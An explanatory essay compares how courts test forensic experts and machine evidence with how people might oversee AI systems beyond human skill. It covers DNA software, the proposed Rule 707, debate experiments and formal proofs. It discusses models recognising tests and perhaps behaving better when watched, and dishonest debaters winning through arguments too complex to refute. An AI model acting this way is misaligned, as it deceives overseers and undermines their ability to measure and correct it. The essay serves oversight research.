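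Blind testing is easiest for drugs, blood alcohol and fingerprints, because a laboratory can make samples with known answers. It is harder for pathologists who investigate children's deaths, because nobody can stage a death as a test. Testing bite-mark analysis would be easier than it seems, because forensic dentists often work from photographs, and a prosecutor's office could send them pictures of a bite whose source it knows.

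## Machine evidence and AI systems that exceed their judges

Courts already hear evidence from software that calculates likelihood ratios for DNA, and lawyers have begun to offer AI-altered video. Judges have struggled even with programs whose designers can explain them, and an AI system whose reasoning no available person could follow would be harder to judge. A laboratory could test a machine the way Houston blind-tests its examiners, by measuring how often its answers are right, which doesn't require knowing how it reached them.

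### Software that interprets DNA mixtures

A person has two DNA variants at each location a laboratory tests, and these appear as peaks on a chart. If a stain contains DNA from two people and the chart shows two tall peaks and two short ones, an analyst can reasonably assign the tall pair to whoever left more DNA. With four people and very little DNA, peaks overlap, some fail to appear, and testing creates false ones.

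Laboratories interpret such mixtures with probabilistic genotyping software. The program tries many combinations of possible contributors and calculates how well each would explain the peaks. It then reports a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the peaks would be if the suspect had contributed with how probable they would be if an unknown person had contributed instead.

In 2023 William Thompson, who studies forensic evidence, analyzed a federal case in which the two leading DNA interpretation programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, had been used on the same faint sample. STRmix gave a ratio of 24 in favor of the suspect not having contributed, while TrueAllele gave at least 1.2 million in favor of his having done so, a difference of a factor of about 29 million. Thompson traced the gap to modeling choices, such as how faint a peak had to be before the program ignored it. Nobody knew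 who had left the DNA, so the case could not show which program was right. Testing the programs on mixtures made from known volunteers' DNA can show this, at least for samples of similar quality.

Defense lawyers have also asked to read the programs' source code, which companies protect as a trade secret. In 2016 Valerie Caproni, a federal judge who now sits on the evidence rules committee, ordered disclosure of the code for New York City's own program. A defense expert found that the program dropped some data in a way the laboratory had not publicly described. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered that a defendant's experts be given access to TrueAllele's code. The program had about 170,000 lines, and its maker estimated that one person would need more than eight years to read them.

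Reading code can reveal a mistake that testing missed, but it can't give an error rate. It helps much less with modern AI, because a neural network's behavior depends mostly on billions of numbers set during training, and a reader can interpret few of them.

### The enhanced video in Puloka

In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), the defense offered the AI evidence. Prosecutors had charged Joshua Puloka over a shooting that killed three people outside a bar near Seattle. A bystander had filmed part of it on a phone, and a filmmaker working for the defense sharpened the video with commercial AI software. He did not know what videos the software's developers had trained it on.

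A forensic video analyst for the prosecution testified that the enhanced video contained about sixteen times as many pixels as the original. The software had filled in the extra pixels by predicting what belonged there. Judge Leroy McCullough applied the Frye test and excluded the enhanced video because forensic video analysts did not accept the technique.

McCullough's ruling seems right, and he didn't have to understand the software to reach it. Jurors may think a sharper picture shows them more of the event, when the added detail comes from other videos. The original footage was still available, so the defense lost little real information when he excluded the enhanced copy.

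### The gap that Rule 707 would fill

If a human expert relies on AI, Rule 702 already lets the judge examine the AI's reliability, but the rule does not clearly apply if nobody testifies as an expert. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a facial recognition result introduced by someone who only pressed the button. A party might also submit a printout with a certificate of authenticity, which does not show that the printout is correct.

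The committee's first draft, in May 2025, required machine-generated output to meet the reliability conditions of Rule 702 if a human witness giving the same opinion would have to meet them. For example, according to Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) materials, a party that used AI to calculate damages without calling a damages expert would have to show, among other things, that the AI had adequate data. The draft exempted basic scientific instruments and "routinely relied upon commercial software." The version published that August exempted only simple instruments, such as thermometers. The committee had voted 8–1 to publish, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

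The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Many commenters objected to the phrase "machine-generated." The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that a computer printout is literally machine-generated. Plaintiffs' lawyers worried about routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage (American Association for Justice, *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence*, 2026). Others expected that only rich parties could afford experts on complex systems. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) adds that the makers of many of the best tools don't want to disclose how the tools work.

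Commenters also disagreed about whether courts needed a rule yet. Some saw no problem to solve, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that courts were already receiving AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Their argument is the stronger one if the defense seldom objects, because reported rulings would not then show the problem.

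### The May 2026 redraft

The committee rewrote the proposal in May 2026 to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general. Under the new text, the party offering the evidence would have to give the other side reasonable notice and ordinarily provide an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

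The draft note tells judges what to look for:

- The training data represent the population involved in the case.
- Someone has validated the system in similar conditions.
- The system keeps records, so that others can reproduce or audit its output.
- People independent of the developer have evaluated it, and the opponent can get access to it.
- The opponent has received about as much explanation as a human expert would have to give.

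A judge can check most of these without knowing how the system works. Under the note, judges should usually exclude the output of systems that nobody can explain. The proponent can still get it admitted by having an expert describe the system's training and by showing, for instance through validation studies, that its error rate is low. This requirement is close to what PCAST wanted for firearms examiners and stricter than what courts required of forensic dentists.

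Once the judge admits the output, the proponent could present it to the jury without an expert, and nobody can cross-examine software. The note suggests telling jurors that machines make mistakes. The new definition is still broad, covering any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations for human-defined objectives, which arguably includes the software that estimates a car's arrival time.

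### What followed the Boston symposium

Instead of sending the redraft out for comment, the committee first asked technology experts to discuss it, along with a separate draft on deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video). The experts met in Boston on October 15, 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), panelists had trouble saying how AI-generated conclusions differ from ordinary uses of software.

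Much of the discussion was about deepfakes. N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA Sobre el Riesgo* reports that an OpenAI policy adviser doubted any scientific method would be able to detect AI-generated images in the future. But only 15 of 931 judges in a federal survey had handled a case in which someone challenged evidence as a deepfake.

In early November, after the symposium, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. Even before the symposium, Bloomberg Law had calculated in *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

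Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, would treat AI output as hearsay. The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. In an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he points out that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit. The hearsay rule would block that testimony without any inquiry into the software. But hearsay has exceptions, and the broadest one depends on whether a statement is trustworthy, so judges would still have to decide in some cases whether the AI output is trustworthy.

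Ontario has moved faster. A committee there has sent the attorney general civil rules that would require parties to disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). The Toronto Lawyers' Association had argued that existing law was enough. Wilbur reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026) that the text was due in November.

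### Tests with known answers

Suppose an AI system reports that a bridge it designed is safe, but no engineer can fully analyze the design. The people deciding whether to build it are in the position of Hand's jury, except that no better-informed human can advise them. They could still use the courts' methods for checking experts, but each depends on conditions that AI may not meet.

A known-answer test needs someone who knows the answers, questions that resemble the real work, and a subject that behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. For problems beyond human ability, people may not know the answers yet. Testers can sometimes wait to see what happens, as with a weather forecast, or withhold a known experimental result from the system. Otherwise they have to test the system on easier questions and assume that it is as accurate on the harder ones.

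Current models can often tell when they are being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that if it were given one random example of each kind, it would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Models did better on transcripts in which an AI carried out tasks than on ordinary conversations.

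The study shows that models can recognize tests, but it doesn't show that they behave better during them. If a model did both, tests could greatly understate its error rate. Suppose it gives wrong answers in 5 percent of real cases, but recognizes 80 percent of tests and makes no mistakes on those. In 1,000 tests it would make about ten mistakes, for a measured error rate of 1 percent. Like the Houston laboratory, developers could disguise their tests, for instance by building them from real requests.

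### Second opinions from other models

A second AI model, like a second examiner, is a weak check on the first if both make the same errors. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text by similar methods, so they may not be as independent as a court would want.

Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are by looking at agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce. They adjusted for accuracy because two accurate models agree whenever both are right. If two models each answer 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, they will agree 82 percent of the time. The study found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, and that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that on one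 set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

Second opinions can still be useful despite these results, because a developer can measure which pairs of models share the fewest errors on questions with known answers and use those pairs. Courts could not do this with bite-mark dentists because nobody had recorded the dentists' errors. But the measurements cover only questions that humans can already answer, and the models' errors may overlap more on harder questions.

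### Opposing experts and AI debate

Cross-examination and rival experts work best when both sides have similar ability and the judge can follow the dispute. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge chooses between them. Proponents hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it.

Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) tested the idea with human debaters. Judges answered questions about long stories that only the debaters could read, though the debaters could show them quotations. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent of the time after hearing from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

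Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had AI models debate similar questions. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when they had neither the story nor a debate. For weaker AI judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive, without retraining them, by generating several draft arguments and keeping the one a model rated most convincing. This made the judges more accurate, because it helped the debater with the true answer more than its opponent.

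In these experiments, though, the judge's main disadvantage was not having the story, and a quotation from it can settle an argument about what it says. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) also tried tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a weak AI judge could see the whole question but was less skilled than the debaters. Debate still beat a single adviser. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results of that comparison were mixed on other tasks. A superhuman AI would be more skilled than its judge, so the mixed results are more relevant to it.

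Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had AI models of different strength play games in which one tried to catch or outargue the other, and rated them the way chess players are rated. They then calculated how often the weaker side would succeed against an opponent rated 400 points higher, a gap at which the stronger chess player expects to take about 91 percent of the points. The estimate was 52 percent for debate but 10 percent for finding a flaw deliberately hidden in computer code. These figures come from a mathematical model fitted to simple games, so they are better evidence of a decline than of its exact size.

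A debater might also win with an argument too complicated to refute. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. The dishonest side breaks a false claim into many plausible steps, and the honest side knows one must be wrong but can't find it. Cross-examination fails in the same way when a lawyer senses that an expert is mistaken but doesn't know which question to ask.

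Persuasive skill makes a one-sided hearing more dangerous. In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The study did not test judges in court. But an overseer who hears from only one such system is in a worse position than a jury that hears only the prosecution's expert, because the expert is usually less persuasive than a debate champion.

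### Rerunning the witness

Overseers can ask an AI the same question a thousand times, vary one irrelevant detail, and start each run with no memory of the last. Courts can't do this with a human witness. An examiner who repeats a comparison may remember the first answer, whereas Thompson's two DNA programs could at least reanalyze the same data with different settings.

Running a model several times and taking the majority answer removes most random mistakes. If a model is wrong in 10 percent of runs and the errors are independent, the majority of five runs will be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. But if the model learned something false in training, it will probably repeat the error in all five. The overseer then needs to test the answer another way, such as with a physical experiment, just as a drug laboratory needs somebody to retest the powder rather than reread the report.

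A track record requires many answers that someone has since checked, all from a system that has not changed. AI can build one much faster than a person. But developers replace models every few months, and a new version may make different mistakes. A good record on routine work is also weak evidence of how a system will behave in a rare case where a false answer would benefit it. Annie Dookhan's falsified drug test results, for example, looked normal.

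### Output that anyone can check

Sometimes an overseer can check an answer without trusting its source. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone who is given 83 and 97 can multiply them to check.

Formally verified proofs extend this to advanced mathematics. The author writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a precise language such as Lean. A small program then checks each step against the rules and rejects the proof if any step is invalid, however persuasive its author. People still have to trust the checker. They also have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means, because the program will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

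In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, so a mathematician can concentrate on the definitions and the statement of the theorem while software checks the steps. The others need the same slow human review as any difficult paper, and OpenAI warned that they could contain errors. The same model wrote both groups, so its reputation is no reason to trust one more than the other.

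Few courtroom questions can take this form. A formal proof cannot establish that a pistol fired a cartridge, because that depends on what happened in a shop one night. An AI could prove that a likelihood ratio follows from a stated model, which would catch arithmetic and coding errors, but someone would still have to decide whether the model fits the evidence. Likewise, software can verify a calculation about stress in the bridge's steel, but not that the builders used the steel in the drawings.

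### Where the courtroom comparison fails

When judges don't understand forensic science, other people do. Courts were wrong about arson and bullet lead at a time when fire scientists and metallurgists could have explained why, even if nobody had called them. If an AI exceeds every human in a field, there may be no such experts to appoint to a commission. Overseers could ask other AI systems, but they would then have to judge those systems as well.

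Human experts can also lose a license or go to prison for lying. These threats did not stop Dookhan, but they probably deter others. Courts have no comparable way to penalize an AI. They can penalize the company behind it, but the company may not know that the AI's answer was false.

In other respects, overseers of an AI system have more power than courts. They can record everything the system does, study its internal workings, and withhold access to anything dangerous while they test it. They can also retrain it, which no judge can do to a witness. But if people reward answers they find convincing, retraining may produce a system that is better at convincing them, much as lawyers who prefer confident experts get more confident testimony.

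DNA testing also provided an independent check on bite-mark and hair comparison. Events will provide such a check on some AI claims, such as a claim that a bridge will stand. A claim that a new AI system will remain safe once people depend on it may have no independent check until the system fails.
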